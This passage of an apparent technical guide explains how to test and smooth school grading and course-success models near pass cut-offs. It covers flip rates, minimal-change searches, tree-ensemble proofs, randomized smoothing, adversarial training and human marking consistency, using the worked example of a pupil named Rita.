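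For each step, they draw a second version of the curve that replaces the step with a straight line between the neighbouring thresholds. They then compare how well the two versions explain what happened to the patients:

test value = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the straight line

A curve has a higher log-likelihood when it makes the observed outcomes more probable, so a positive value favours the step. Refitting the model on random resamples of the data shows how uncertain the result is. Another test is to look for places where a curve changes direction.

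In the oldest of three datasets from one hospital, the risk of death rose suddenly at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps were smoother in the later data, but a jump at age 80 appeared in all three datasets. In the newest data, patients with moderately high creatinine, a blood value that rises when the kidneys fail, had the highest risk, and those with much higher values had a lower risk. Doctors used a kidney-replacement treatment much more often at the higher values, which probably explains the pattern, although the study can't prove it.

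Something similar could happen in a school. Suppose teachers meet the parents of every pupil who reaches 10 absences, and the meetings help. Past pupils with 10 absences may then have done better than those with 9, and a model trained on their records would predict a higher mark after the tenth absence. This increase would reflect a real pattern in the data, but if the school used the predictions to decide who needs help, it might stop holding the meetings that produced the good results. Lengerich and colleagues warn of the same danger for patients who do well because of their treatment.

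A step can also appear by chance where there are few records, which is why the resampling is needed. If possible, the tester should use records that played no part in fitting the curve, since a step fitted to the same data has an advantage over the straight line. Even if the tester finds no steps at round numbers, there may be some elsewhere, such as between 7 and 8 absences.

### Step 3: Measure the flip rate

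The next step extends the test to all pupils. The tester takes n records, alters each one K times with changes of size b and counts the grades that differ from the original ones:

flip rate at size b = number of altered records with a different grade / (n × K)

Suppose the tester alters the second marks of 200 pupils 20 times each, using the errors measured in step 1. The table shows an invented result, grouped by the pupils' margins.

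| Margin before the change | Pupils | Altered records | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 40 | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 40 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| More than 1.0 | 120 | 2,400 | 24 | 1% |
| All pupils | 200 | 4,000 | 344 | 8.6% |

The flip rate near the cut-offs is much higher than the overall rate of 8.6%. Flips in the first row are hard to avoid with any model. The 24 flips in the third row are more suspicious, because a small error must have moved the score by more than a full mark. They could all belong to two or three pupils, and the plots from step 2 would show where in their records the jump occurs.

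The tester should repeat the measurement with larger changes and plot the flip rate against the size of the change. The rate should rise as changes to important inputs get larger. Prakash R and colleagues point out that a model that hardly responds to large changes in these inputs may be too simple to have learned the pattern in the data.

They measure how far the scores move, which also reveals instability that doesn't change any grades. For one record, their measure is

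volatility = √(sum of (altered score − original score)² / K)

and the average over all records gives a figure for the model. If Rita's score of 10.15 becomes 10.10, 10.15, 10.20 and 9.35 in four trials, her volatility is about 0.40, mostly because of the last one. The formula uses the model's original score instead of the pupil's actual final mark. A comparison with the final mark would combine instability with ordinary prediction errors.

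The researchers set no limit above which a model fails and recommend the measure mainly for comparing models. A large value can also mean that the model has correctly learned a sharp change, such as a school rule that takes effect at 8 absences.

How much a low flip rate shows depends on the number of pupils tested. If the tester alters the records of 300 randomly chosen pupils once each and finds no flips, the true rate could still be 1%, since at that rate about 5% of such tests would find none. Altering the same 300 records more times would reveal more about those pupils but little about others. The flip rate also covers only records with an error, so the share of all pupils affected is smaller. If a wrong absence flips 5% of grades and 4% of records contain one, only about 0.2% of all pupils get a different predicted grade because of it.

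### Step 4: Search for the smallest change that flips the grade

Random changes may miss the one combination that matters, so the tester should also search for the smallest change to each record that alters its grade. In mathematical terms, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to grade(x′) ≠ grade(x)

where x is the original record, x′ the altered one and d the distance between them. The answer depends on how the tester measures distance. With the linear formula used earlier, Rita scores 10.15, and several changes would make her fail:

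| Change | New score | Entries changed | Total steps | Share of the scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mark 9 instead of 10 | 9.35 | 1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 11 absences instead of 7 | 9.95 | 1 | 4 | 4.3% |
| First mark 9 instead of 10, and 8 absences instead of 7 | 9.95 | 2 | 2 | 6.1% |

The wrong second mark is the smallest change if the tester counts steps, but the extra absences are the smallest as a share of each scale. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for data in tables, therefore measures both distance and the number of entries changed, and checks whether the altered record fits the distribution of the data. It includes searches for the smallest change and searches within a fixed limit. A school could use the second kind to test whether any change of up to two absences and one mark would flip a grade.

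For a short record, a computer can test every small change. If a record has 32 entries and each has five other possible values, there are 160 ways to change one entry, 12,400 ways to change two, and 620,000 ways to change three. For changes to more entries, the tester needs a more selective search.

The search must also produce records that could exist. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, use four kinds of rule, which apply to Rita as follows:

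- Some entries can't change. If the school's computer fills in the year group, a pupil's questionnaire can't alter it.
- Each entry has a range, such as 0 to 20 for a mark.
- Each entry has a type. Absences are whole numbers, and a yes/no entry can't be 0.4.
- Some entries depend on others. If the record includes the average of Rita's two marks and her second mark drops from 10 to 9, the average must drop from 10 to 9.5.

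Ignoring the rules for valid student records can make a model look more robust than it is. A search may produce only invalid records, which the school's software would reject, and miss a valid one that flips the grade. Ignoring the rules can also make the model look less robust than it is, if the tester counts invalid records as successful flips.

The benchmark tested five types of neural network on tasks such as credit scoring and detecting fraudulent web addresses. On the credit data, their ordinary accuracy was similar, between 66.4% and 69.5%. When a search program altered the applications within the rules, one network's accuracy fell to 53.6%, while the other four fell to between 0% and 7.9%. Ordinary accuracy could not have been used to predict which models would fail. The networks that detected malicious software, by contrast, lost at most 2 percentage points.

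These figures describe the worst case the program could find, so they don't predict the effect of accidental errors in school records. Simonetto and colleagues also acknowledge that better search methods may appear. A search that finds no way to flip Rita's grade may have missed one.

### Step 5: Look for a proof

For decision trees, a program can sometimes prove that no such change exists. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to do this for random forests and boosted trees. The method uses the fact that only the thresholds matter. Suppose a model adds up the outputs of three trees:

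- The first gives 3.5 for fewer than 7.5 absences and 3.3 otherwise.
- The second gives 3.4 for fewer than 9.5 absences and 3.1 otherwise.
- The third gives 3.4 for a second mark above 9.5 and 2.6 otherwise.

Three yes/no comparisons give eight combinations of answers, but two are impossible because no pupil can have both fewer than 7.5 and more than 9.5 absences. The remaining six cover every pupil.

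| Absences | Second mark up to 9 | Second mark of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 8 or 9 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| 10 or more | 9.0 | 9.8 |

Rita scores 10.3. The table shows that, if her marks are correct, she would fail with three extra absences but not with one or two.

A real model may have 1,000 trees and far too many combinations to list. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each comparison in the trees has one such variable. The inequalities exclude contradictory answers, select one leaf per tree and require the total to fall on the other side of the cut-off. A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest change that meets these conditions. The tester can add rules about which records are possible, for example that exactly one of several columns for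 the mother's job contains a "yes".

If the solver reports that the conditions contradict each other, no change within the rules can flip the grade, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains. But the solver may also run out of time, leaving it unknown whether such a change exists. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes Veritas, a newer program that is faster than the original method but can also time out.

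Kantchelian and colleagues tried their method on images of handwritten digits. The solver handled an ordinary model with 1,000 boosted trees. They then trained a model with deeper trees to resist changes to a small number of pixels. The solver hadn't finished analyzing this model after a day on a six-core computer. The model resisted such changes better, but it had become more sensitive when they measured the size of a change in other ways. A tester who used only one measure could therefore approve a model that had become more sensitive by another.

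For a neural network, a cheaper approach is to calculate limits that the score can't cross. The safe distance described earlier is one way of doing this. Another is to follow the range of possible inputs through the network. Suppose Rita may have 7 to 9 absences, one unit computes A = absences − 5, another computes B = absences − 6, and the score is

10.9 − 0.5 × A + 0.4 × B

A lies between 2 and 4, and B between 1 and 3. Taking the worst value of each, A = 4 and B = 1, gives a lower limit of 10.9 − 2.0 + 0.4 = 9.3, which doesn't guarantee a pass. But A and B always rise together, so those two values never occur at once, and Rita's score falls only from 10.3 to 10.1. The limit is correct but lower than it needs to be, and the gap can grow with each layer.

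An exact calculation for a ReLU network must account for whether each unit's output is zero or positive. If 20 units could be zero or positive within the permitted range, there are about a million combinations. Solvers can exclude many of them at once, but the calculation may still take too long for large networks.

A proof covers only one trained model, one record and the changes the tester allowed. It can't show that the grade is right. If the school retrained the model, it would need a new proof.

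### Testing a grader of written work

Text has no natural unit of change, so the tester compares the grades of real answers with those of rewritten versions, using the same instructions and settings for both. The *perturber* software mentioned earlier offers 68 kinds of edit, such as typing errors, extra spaces and paraphrases, and applies one at a time. If a grade changes, the tester knows which kind of edit to examine. Most of the edits are exactly repeatable, so a school can test another grader with the same rewritten answers.

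The tester must then check that each rewrite kept the original meaning. For the software *perturber*, an LLM compared 313 pairs of texts. It judged the meaning unchanged in all pairs with altered layout or added spaces and quotation marks, but in only 74% of those with changes to individual words. On average, the edits that the software classes as harmless kept the meaning in 67% of cases. Some of the low percentages have special causes, such as adding an emotional opening to a question, but a tester who assumed that all the edits were harmless would count many correct grade changes as the model's errors.

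Automatic measures of similarity are a poor substitute for this check. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026), a person rated altered questions from 0 (no relevant change) to 3 (the change clearly supports a different answer). The distance between numerical representations of two texts, a common measure of similarity, had almost no correlation with these ratings. Ratings from an LLM that received the question and the rating rules had a correlation of 0.89 with them. The paper covers question answering, but the same approach could work for grading if the LLM also receives the rubric. This LLM should be a different model from the grader, and a teacher should check a sample of its ratings.

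Le and colleagues expect a model's predictions to stay the same after weak changes to the input and to change after strong ones. A school can test for both with the same student answers by pairing each harmless paraphrase with a version that contains a factual error or omits a step that the rubric rewards. A grader whose grades stay the same in both cases is overstable, even if it does well on the paraphrases.

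Grading the unaltered answers more than once shows how much grades vary by chance. Suppose 8 of 100 grades change when the grader marks the same answers twice, and 14 change between the original and the paraphrased answers. The paraphrases then account for only about 6 of the 14. With so few answers, that difference could also be chance, so it is better to grade each version several times and compare the average scores.

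The tester should count changed grades as well as measure accuracy, because opposite changes can cancel out. In an early result from the *perturber* project, swapping easily confused words hardly changed any model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

Passing the test shows only that the grader can handle the rewrites it was given. Nobody can test every possible rewrite. If 20 words in Rita's answer each have five acceptable synonyms, the answer has 6²⁰ possible versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

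## Ways to make a model's output change gradually

If testing shows that an eighth absence lowers Rita's predicted mark by 1.9, the developer can make the mark fall in smaller steps. Some methods change the form of the model, others change its training data, and one combines the unchanged model's predictions for many altered copies of a record. All of them can reduce accuracy, and a gradual score can still put a pupil on the wrong side of the cut-off.

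### Averaging many trees

The random forest described earlier reduced the drop at the eighth absence from 1.9 to 0.19 because it averages trees that split in different places. In 2002, the statisticians Bühlmann and Yu concluded that, for trees with a single split, the average is a weighted mix of trees with different split points. They therefore described averaging as "a smoothing operation", as quoted in *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap* (2019).

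Averaging can smooth predictions less when the trees are larger. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024) compared single trees with averages of trees trained on random subsets of simulated data. Averaging visibly rounded off the step when each tree had one split, but not when each had three. In both cases, predictions near the split varied less from one simulated dataset to the next. This would help a school that retrains its model every year, even if the step remained.

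*Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) describes experiments by Grandvalet which suggest that averaging doesn't always reduce variation, but does weaken the influence of unusual records. If each tree is trained on a random half of the past pupils, one pupil with 8 absences and an exceptionally low mark can affect only about half of the trees.

The main drawback of a forest is that nobody can read 100 trees as a set of rules. Adding more trees also has limited value. Liu and colleagues found that smoothing the predictions of a finished forest generally improved accuracy more than growing ten times as many trees. They chose the amount of smoothing by testing each tree on records not used to train it. The amount matters because too much smoothing flattens real sharp peaks in the predictions.

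### Soft splits

An ordinary decision tree sends a pupil down one branch only. A soft split sends her down both and takes a weighted average of the two predictions. For the tree that predicts 10.8 below 7.5 absences and 8.9 above, the developer could use

weight on the 10.8 branch = 1 / (1 + exp((absences − 7.5) / width))

and give the rest of the weight to the 8.9 branch. The width sets how gradually the weight moves from one branch to the other. As *SoftBart* (2022) explains, a width close to zero gives the ordinary tree again.

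| Width | 6 absences | 7 absences | 8 absences | 9 absences | Drop at the eighth absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard split | 10.80 | 10.80 | 8.90 | 8.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 10.71 | 10.29 | 9.41 | 8.99 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 10.19 | 9.97 | 9.73 | 9.51 | 0.24 |

With a width of 2, the drop shrinks from 1.9 to 0.24, but the model now predicts that Rita fails with her actual 7 absences. An even mix of the two branches gives 9.85, below the pass mark of 10, so the 10.8 branch needs more than half of the weight for a pupil to pass. The prediction now crosses 10 at about 6.9 absences instead of 7.5.

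The smoother prediction is also less accurate here. For the five past pupils with 7 absences, who averaged 10.6, the soft split's prediction is 0.63 too low and the hard split's is 0.2 too high. For the five with 8 absences, who averaged 9.0, the soft split's prediction is 0.73 too high and the hard split's is 0.1 too low.

A learning program would normally fit the width and the two predictions to the data. For these twenty pupils, a width of a third of an absence with predictions of 11.0 and 8.8 fits the group averages better than the hard split does. But the eighth absence still lowers the predicted mark by 1.4. If past marks really fell sharply between 7 and 8 absences, a soft split that changes gradually there won't match them.

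In a tree with several splits, the weights multiply. If Rita has a weight of 0.56 at the first split and 0.70 at the second, the leaf at the end of that path has 39% of the weight in her prediction. *Distributed Decision Trees* (2014) gives the general formula, in which every leaf contributes to every prediction. A teacher can therefore no longer explain a forecast by following one path. Training also takes more work because the program still has to find the best input for each split. *Distributional Adaptive Soft Regression Trees* (2022) notes that this search can require a lot of computing when there are many inputs.

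### Limits on slope

A neural network's score changes without jumps but can still change steeply, as in the earlier example where the eighth absence lowered the score by 1.5 marks. A developer can prevent this by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, or maximum slope. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, limit it by scaling down the network's weights whenever they become too large. Each layer then has a maximum slope, and the slope of the whole network can't exceed the product of these maximums. If a network has three layers with limits of 1, 1 and 0.5, one extra absence can change the score by at most 0.5 marks.

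The same limit would be too strict for the second test, where each mark changes the score by 0.8 in the linear formula. Nolte and colleagues' method lets the developer set a separate limit for each input. A school could let the score change by up to 0.2 marks per absence and up to 1 mark for each mark on the second test.

A limit on the weights can also restrict the network more than the developer intended. A network with ReLU units and a maximum slope of 1 in every layer can't reproduce a V-shaped curve, even though the curve's slope never exceeds 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so part of the slope disappears at each layer. Nolte and colleagues therefore use a function that sorts small groups of numbers, which preserves the slope because it only rearranges them.

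In a small demonstration with one input, an unrestricted network fit random noise in its training data and gave erratic predictions outside the range of that data. The restricted network's predictions were much smoother. Nolte and colleagues developed the method for an experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where it classifies particle decays as the data arrive. This use shows that the method can work outside a demonstration, although particle collisions provide far more data than a school has.

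Limiting how much a prediction can change per absence is harmful if real marks change faster. If students with more than 7 absences are banned from the final exam, for example, the ban might lower their marks by 4 on average. A model whose prediction can change by only 0.2 marks per absence would then be badly wrong for students with 7 absences, 8 absences, or both, no matter how many records it is trained on.

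### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of an effect. For absences, the rule would be that more absences never raise the prediction when the rest of the record stays the same:

score(record with more absences) ≤ score(same record with fewer absences)

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, show why a developer might need such a rule. They trained models on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, the American test for practising law, from their average university grade and law school admission test score. Among students with an admission score of 15, the neural network gave a better prediction to one with an average grade of 2.7 than to one with 3.5, although a higher grade would seem to count in a student's favour, as would a higher admission score. Boosted trees also gave some students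 worse predictions for having better results.

Wang and Gupta then used an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and did not allow either curve to fall. The table shows each model's accuracy on students who were not in its training data.

| Model | Constraints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | None | 94.80% |
| Additive model | None | 94.89% |
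| Additive model | Never falls as either result rises | 94.97% |

The constraint did not reduce accuracy in this test. The table also shows that accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem, since the models that predicted worse outcomes for some better grades scored almost the same as the one that didn't. Such reversals can arise where the data include few students. They can also come from correct data. For example, if one large university gave everybody a 2.7, the model could associate that exact grade with the quality of that university's students.

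In a neural network with a slope limit, one extra term ensures that an additional absence never raises the predicted score. Suppose the limit is 0.5 marks per absence in either direction. If the developer subtracts another 0.5 marks for every absence, the total effect of each absence lies between 0 and −1 marks. Nolte and colleagues use this construction. It doubles the largest possible slope, so the developer should start with half the limit she wants.

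A monotonic constraint alone doesn't make the score change gradually. All four models compared earlier already satisfy the constraint for absences in Rita's case, including the tree whose prediction drops by 1.9. The constraint does remove reversals, such as the earlier glitch where the predictions for 7, 8 and 9 absences were 10.4, 9.8 and 10.4. If all three count equally, the closest predictions that satisfy the constraint are 10.4, 10.1 and 10.1, and the pupil passes in each case.

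The constraint can also reduce measured accuracy when the past data reflect something the school doesn't want to copy. In Wang and Gupta's example, a model that scores job applicants has learned from biased decisions to count long experience against older people. Requiring that experience never lowers the score makes the model match those decisions less well, which is the purpose of the constraint. In the earlier example of meetings with parents after the tenth absence, the constraint would stop the model from predicting a better mark at 10 absences than at 9.

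### Training on noisy copies

The developer can also change the training data instead of the form of the model. She makes several copies of each past record, adds small random changes to the inputs, keeps the final mark the same and trains the model on all the copies. Since copies with 7 and 8 absences can have the same mark, the model tends to make similar predictions for them. In the blood-test simulation described earlier, this training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

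*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to make the output change gradually without making noisy copies of the records. It works for models that add up stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. The method calculates the probability that noise would move each record across the split and counts the record partly on each side. If the split is at 7.5 absences and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one absence, a past pupil with 7 absences has a 31% chance of landing above the split. She counts as 0.69 of a pupil below it and 0.31 of a pupil above it.

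Applying this method to the twenty past pupils changes the two predictions from 10.8 and 8.9 to about 10.55 and 9.15. The eighth absence now lowers the predicted grade by 1.4 marks instead of 1.9. The whole drop still occurs between 7 and 8 absences, because training on different data doesn't make a hard split gradual. A neural network trained on noisy copies could spread the change over several absences.

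Adding noise to the training records assumes that the final mark would have been the same for the altered record, which is true of a clerk's typing error but not of a real difference in attendance. If the noise is much larger than the errors in the school's records, the model learns to ignore differences that affect marks.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses noisy copies when the model makes a prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the steps:

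1. Make many copies of the record and add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Report the result that most of the copies received.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate how far the original record can change without altering that result.

With two possible results, the guaranteed distance, or radius, is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority result, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

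In the linear example, Rita scores 10.15 and each mark on the second test adds 0.80 to her score, so her exact safe distance is 0.15 / 0.80, or about 0.19 marks. With noise of σ = 1 mark on that test, a copy passes unless the noise lowers her mark by more than this distance. About 57.4% of copies pass, which gives a guaranteed radius of Φ⁻¹(0.574), also about 0.19 marks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two distances always agree for linear models.

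The method works the same way for any model because its formula uses only the results of the copies. Its guarantee is also the best possible without knowing more about the model, since for any larger change, some model with the same vote could give a different result.

For most models, the school can only estimate the share p from a sample of copies and must allow for sampling error. Suppose 57.4% of the copies pass and the school accepts a 0.1% risk that its guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 copies, it can guarantee that the prediction will hold only for changes of up to about 0.06 marks. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 0.17 marks. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph in one of their experiments. A prediction without a guarantee needs far fewer copies, but the method may give no answer if the vote is close. It gave no answer 12% of the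 time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

More noise allows larger guarantees but makes the model less accurate. On the same photographs, accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. Each of these models had been trained on noisy copies. A model trained only on the originals may fail on noisy inputs. In one of Horváth and colleagues' tests on breast cancer data, the vote was right in 26.3% of cases after training on the original records and in 99.3% after training on noisy ones.

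The vote also doesn't make the grade gradual. If the school applied it to Rita's one-split tree with σ = 2 absences, about 60% of her copies would have fewer than 7.5 absences, and she would pass. With an eighth absence, about 60% would have more, and she would fail. The guaranteed radius is 0.5 absences, the distance to the split. The vote can, however, remove an isolated glitch. If a model passes pupils with 7 or 9 absences but fails those with 8, and a pupil's copies are split equally among the three numbers, two-thirds of the copies pass, and so does the pupil.

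### Exact votes on tables of data

Sampling is unnecessary for stumps. Horváth and colleagues instead calculate the effect of noise on each input separately and combine the results into the exact vote. On a diabetes dataset, ordinary training gave 74.7% accuracy. Their best version was right for 77.9% of people, and for 72.1% it could guarantee a correct result under any change totaling up to 0.05. On pictures of shoes, however, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.2%.

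School records contain many categories, such as the mother's job, and a program can't add a little noise to a category. Horváth and colleagues handle these by assuming the worst possible change. On credit applications, their model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two outcomes) of 74.1%. They could guarantee only 52.7% if any one of the seven categorical entries changed, and 29.3% if any two did. One wrong category may therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy more than a small error in a number would.

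The method covers single trees but not forests of larger trees, and the guarantee applies only to the vote. A school that calculated the guarantee but then used the original model for its forecasts would have no protection. Horváth and colleagues warn that such guarantees could give users a false sense of security.

### Adversarial training of course-success models

Random copies rarely contain the most harmful change. In adversarial training, the program looks for changes that push the model towards a mistake and trains on those. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every input by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error:

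altered record = record + ε × sign of the slope of the error

Rita passes, but lower marks and more absences push her prediction towards a fail. With ε = 0.2, her marks become 9.8 and her absences 7.2, so the linear formula gives 9.95, a fail. The program adds this altered record to the training data with the original result, a pass. A stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and keeps the altered record within a set distance of the original.

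The 2025 thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* tested both methods on neural networks that predict whether students will pass a university course. The inputs described how students used the online material, such as how often they paused a video. Of the six courses, four were open to anyone online and two were for enrolled students, who prepared online before each class. For each course and method, the researchers trained five networks from different random starting points. The table gives their average balanced accuracy.

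| Course | Students | Ordinary training | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Signal Processing 1 | 5,629 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Digital Signal Processing 2 | 4,012 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| African Cities | 5,643 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Geomatics | 452 | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Functional Programming | 218 | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Linear Algebra | 214 | 67% | 63% | 65% |

On the four open courses, adversarial training had no clear effect on accuracy. According to the thesis, the adversarially trained models tended to overfit when they had little training data, meaning that they learned details that didn't apply to other students. The lower FGSM figures for the two smallest courses fit this explanation, but the five networks for each of these courses differed so much that the drops could be due to chance. The ordinary models also did poorly on these courses, so the number of students may not be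 the only cause.

Adversarial training was mainly meant to make explanations more consistent from one network to the next. The thesis first used a method that explains a forecast by finding the smallest changes to a student's data that would alter the forecast. On Digital Signal Processing 1, this method marked 18% of the inputs as important in ordinary models and 5% in adversarially trained ones. With adversarial training, the importance scores also varied less between networks for that course and Geomatics, but not for African Cities.

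Part of this improvement may come from the shorter explanations, because an input's score can't vary if it is always zero. Adversarial training also brought no clear benefit with LIME and SHAP, two other popular ways of explaining a model, and in Linear Algebra their explanations became less consistent.

Consistency matters to the people who use the explanations. In the study, 15 learning scientists saw two sources that disagreed about a student. Their trust fell as the disagreement grew if the sources were models, but stayed the same if they were teaching assistants. A school would have to measure the flip rate before and after adversarial training to learn whether it also makes the forecasts more stable.

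### When smoothing makes a grader overstable

Making a model less sensitive to harmless changes can make it miss important ones. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured this in *Balanced Adversarial Training* using BERT, the network behind one of the essay scorers described earlier. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles marking an answer against a reference. In one test, they replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the result unchanged. In the other, they replaced one word with its opposite, which should usually change the result.

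| Training | Accuracy | Result wrongly changed by synonyms | Result wrongly unchanged by an opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on random synonyms, a version of the noisy-copy method for text, corrected most of the first fault but worsened the second, so the model missed more changes such as "employee" in place of "employers". Accuracy on unaltered sentences hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this. Adversarial training substantially reduced the first fault and barely changed the second, which shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

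The balanced method trains the network on both kinds of change, so that it represents a sentence and its synonym version by similar lists of numbers, and a sentence and its opposite by different ones. This reduced both faults, although the synonym fault remained more than twice as common as with random synonyms. The test used the same kinds of substitution as the training, so the figures don't show whether an added "not" or a missing unit would change the model's output. Some replacements also didn't affect the meaning as intended.

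A model can be proven stable and still give wrong results. Some of the overly insensitive image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* were proven stable. A school would risk the same problem if it required proof that no edit of up to two words could change a science grade, because adding the single word "not" can make a correct answer wrong.

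### Choosing what to smooth

Gradual changes in a model's output can also be misleading when the real outcome changes abruptly. If a school rule bars pupils with 8 absences from the final exam, a model that lowers their forecast by only 0.24 marks understates the effect of being barred.

A developer who knows about the exam rule can keep a hard split at 7.5 absences and use soft splits elsewhere, or give the rule its own yes/no input and allow that input a large effect. *SBAMDT* (2025) describes a model that chooses between hard and soft splits at each branching point, so it can learn both sharp and gradual changes in the same tree. But twenty records are weak evidence of whether a change is sharp or gradual, and a teacher who has read the attendance policy can tell without any data.

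For a grader of written work, the equivalent knowledge is the tester's list of which edits should change the mark and which shouldn't. The developer can turn that list into training examples, as in the balanced method, using a different list for each subject if necessary.

Such knowledge can also be wrong. Suppose some pupils miss lessons because they represent the school in mathematics competitions, and these pupils get the best final marks. The rule that more absences never raise the prediction would then be false for them, and the model would underestimate their marks however many of their records it was trained on. Recording the reason for each absence and applying the rule only to absences that reduce learning would fix this.

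## Deciding grades near a cut-off

Even if a model's score changes smoothly, the school still has to make a decision at the cut-off. The same is true when people do the marking, so ordinary exams provide evidence of how often another marker would give a different grade and how losing a grade can harm a student.

### How often human markers give the expected grade

Exam boards in England check their markers by seeding each marker's online queue with answers that senior examiners have already marked. The marker doesn't know which answers these are. Ofqual calls the senior examiners' mark "definitive", and the definitive grade is the one that follows from it. *Marking consistency metrics*, a report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira that Ofqual published in November 2018, used about 16.4 million mark comparisons, nearly all from these checks, to estimate how often students receive the definitive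 grade. This is a form of classification accuracy, the share of people whom a test puts in the right category.

For a student whose definitive mark is x, in a grade that runs from cut-off a to cut-off b, the calculation is

chance of the definitive grade = Φ((b − x − μ) / σ) − Φ((a − x − μ) / σ)

where μ is the average difference between markers' marks and definitive marks, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and Φ is the function used earlier for the chance of a flip. The researchers then averaged the result over all students' marks.

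Suppose a grade runs from 50 to 60, markers are neither harsh nor generous on average, and σ is 4 marks. A student with a definitive mark of 55 has a 79% chance of getting the definitive grade, but a student with 51 has only a 59% chance. If students' marks are spread evenly across the grade, the average chance is 68%. With the same markers and a grade 20 marks wide, it would be 84%. The average chance therefore depends on the width of the grade as well as on the markers.

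In the 2017 exams, the chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. Sherwood's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* gives figures of about 74% for economics and 56% for history, taken from the report's chart. The chance is lower in essay subjects because qualified markers can reasonably disagree about an essay. Averages for single exam papers were lower than for whole qualifications, at about 88% in mathematics and 51% in history, because errors on different papers partly cancel when the exam board adds up the marks. In every qualification, more than 95% of students received either the definitive grade or one next to it.

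Sherwood weighted the subjects by their number of students and concluded that about one grade in four is wrong. Ofqual disputes the word "wrong". In Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019), its research director argued that if some examiners give an essay 7 and others 8, neither mark is necessarily an error. Even so, if a student needed the 8, her grade depended on who marked her work.

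The estimates rely on answers that exam boards chose for checking, which may be easier or harder to mark than most. They also cover only marking, while a student's result can also vary with the choice of questions or how well the student slept. Sherwood noted in a later article, *Exam marking consistency*, that Ofqual had published the figures by subject only once.

The figures compare markers with a senior examiner, so a school can use them to judge an automated grader's accuracy but not its flip rate.

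### What just missing a grade can cost

In 2013, many sixth forms, colleges and employers in England expected at least a C in GCSE English. *Entry through the narrow door* (Machin, McNally and Ruiz-Valenzuela, 2020) studies what happened to pupils who just missed a C. It uses the marks of 49,231 pupils who took one exam board's higher-level English language paper and got a C or a D. Marks ran from 0 to 300, and a C required 180.

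As in the Wisconsin study, the researchers compared people just above and just below a cut-off. Teachers couldn't push a pupil over the cut-off, because a committee set it after the exam. Pupils' test scores at age 11, sex and ethnicity showed no sudden change at 180, which supports the assumption that pupils landed on one side or the other by chance.

Reviews of marking complicated the comparison. For pupils very close to the cut-off for a C, the chance that the school requested a review was over 60%, compared with about 20% near the cut-offs for higher grades. Some of these pupils then moved up to a C, and they may have differed from those whose schools didn't ask. The researchers therefore compared pupils by their original marks and adjusted for the reviews:

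effect of a C = difference in later outcomes at the cut-off / difference in the share who finally got a C

Suppose everyone just above 180 keeps the C, and 40% of those just below gain one on review, so the chance of having a C differs by 60 percentage points between the two groups. If the share who go on to a higher-level course is 6 percentage points higher in the upper group, the effect of a C is 6 / 0.60 = 10 percentage points. Statisticians call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, because the cut-off changes the chance of a C but doesn't fully determine who gets one.

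Narrowly missing the C made pupils at least 9 percentage points less likely to enrol in a higher-level qualification by age 19, according to The Irish News' *High costs of just missing out on a grade C in GCSE* (2018), which reported on an earlier version of the study. The 2020 version also found that these pupils were less likely to start tertiary education and more likely to be out of both education and work at 18.

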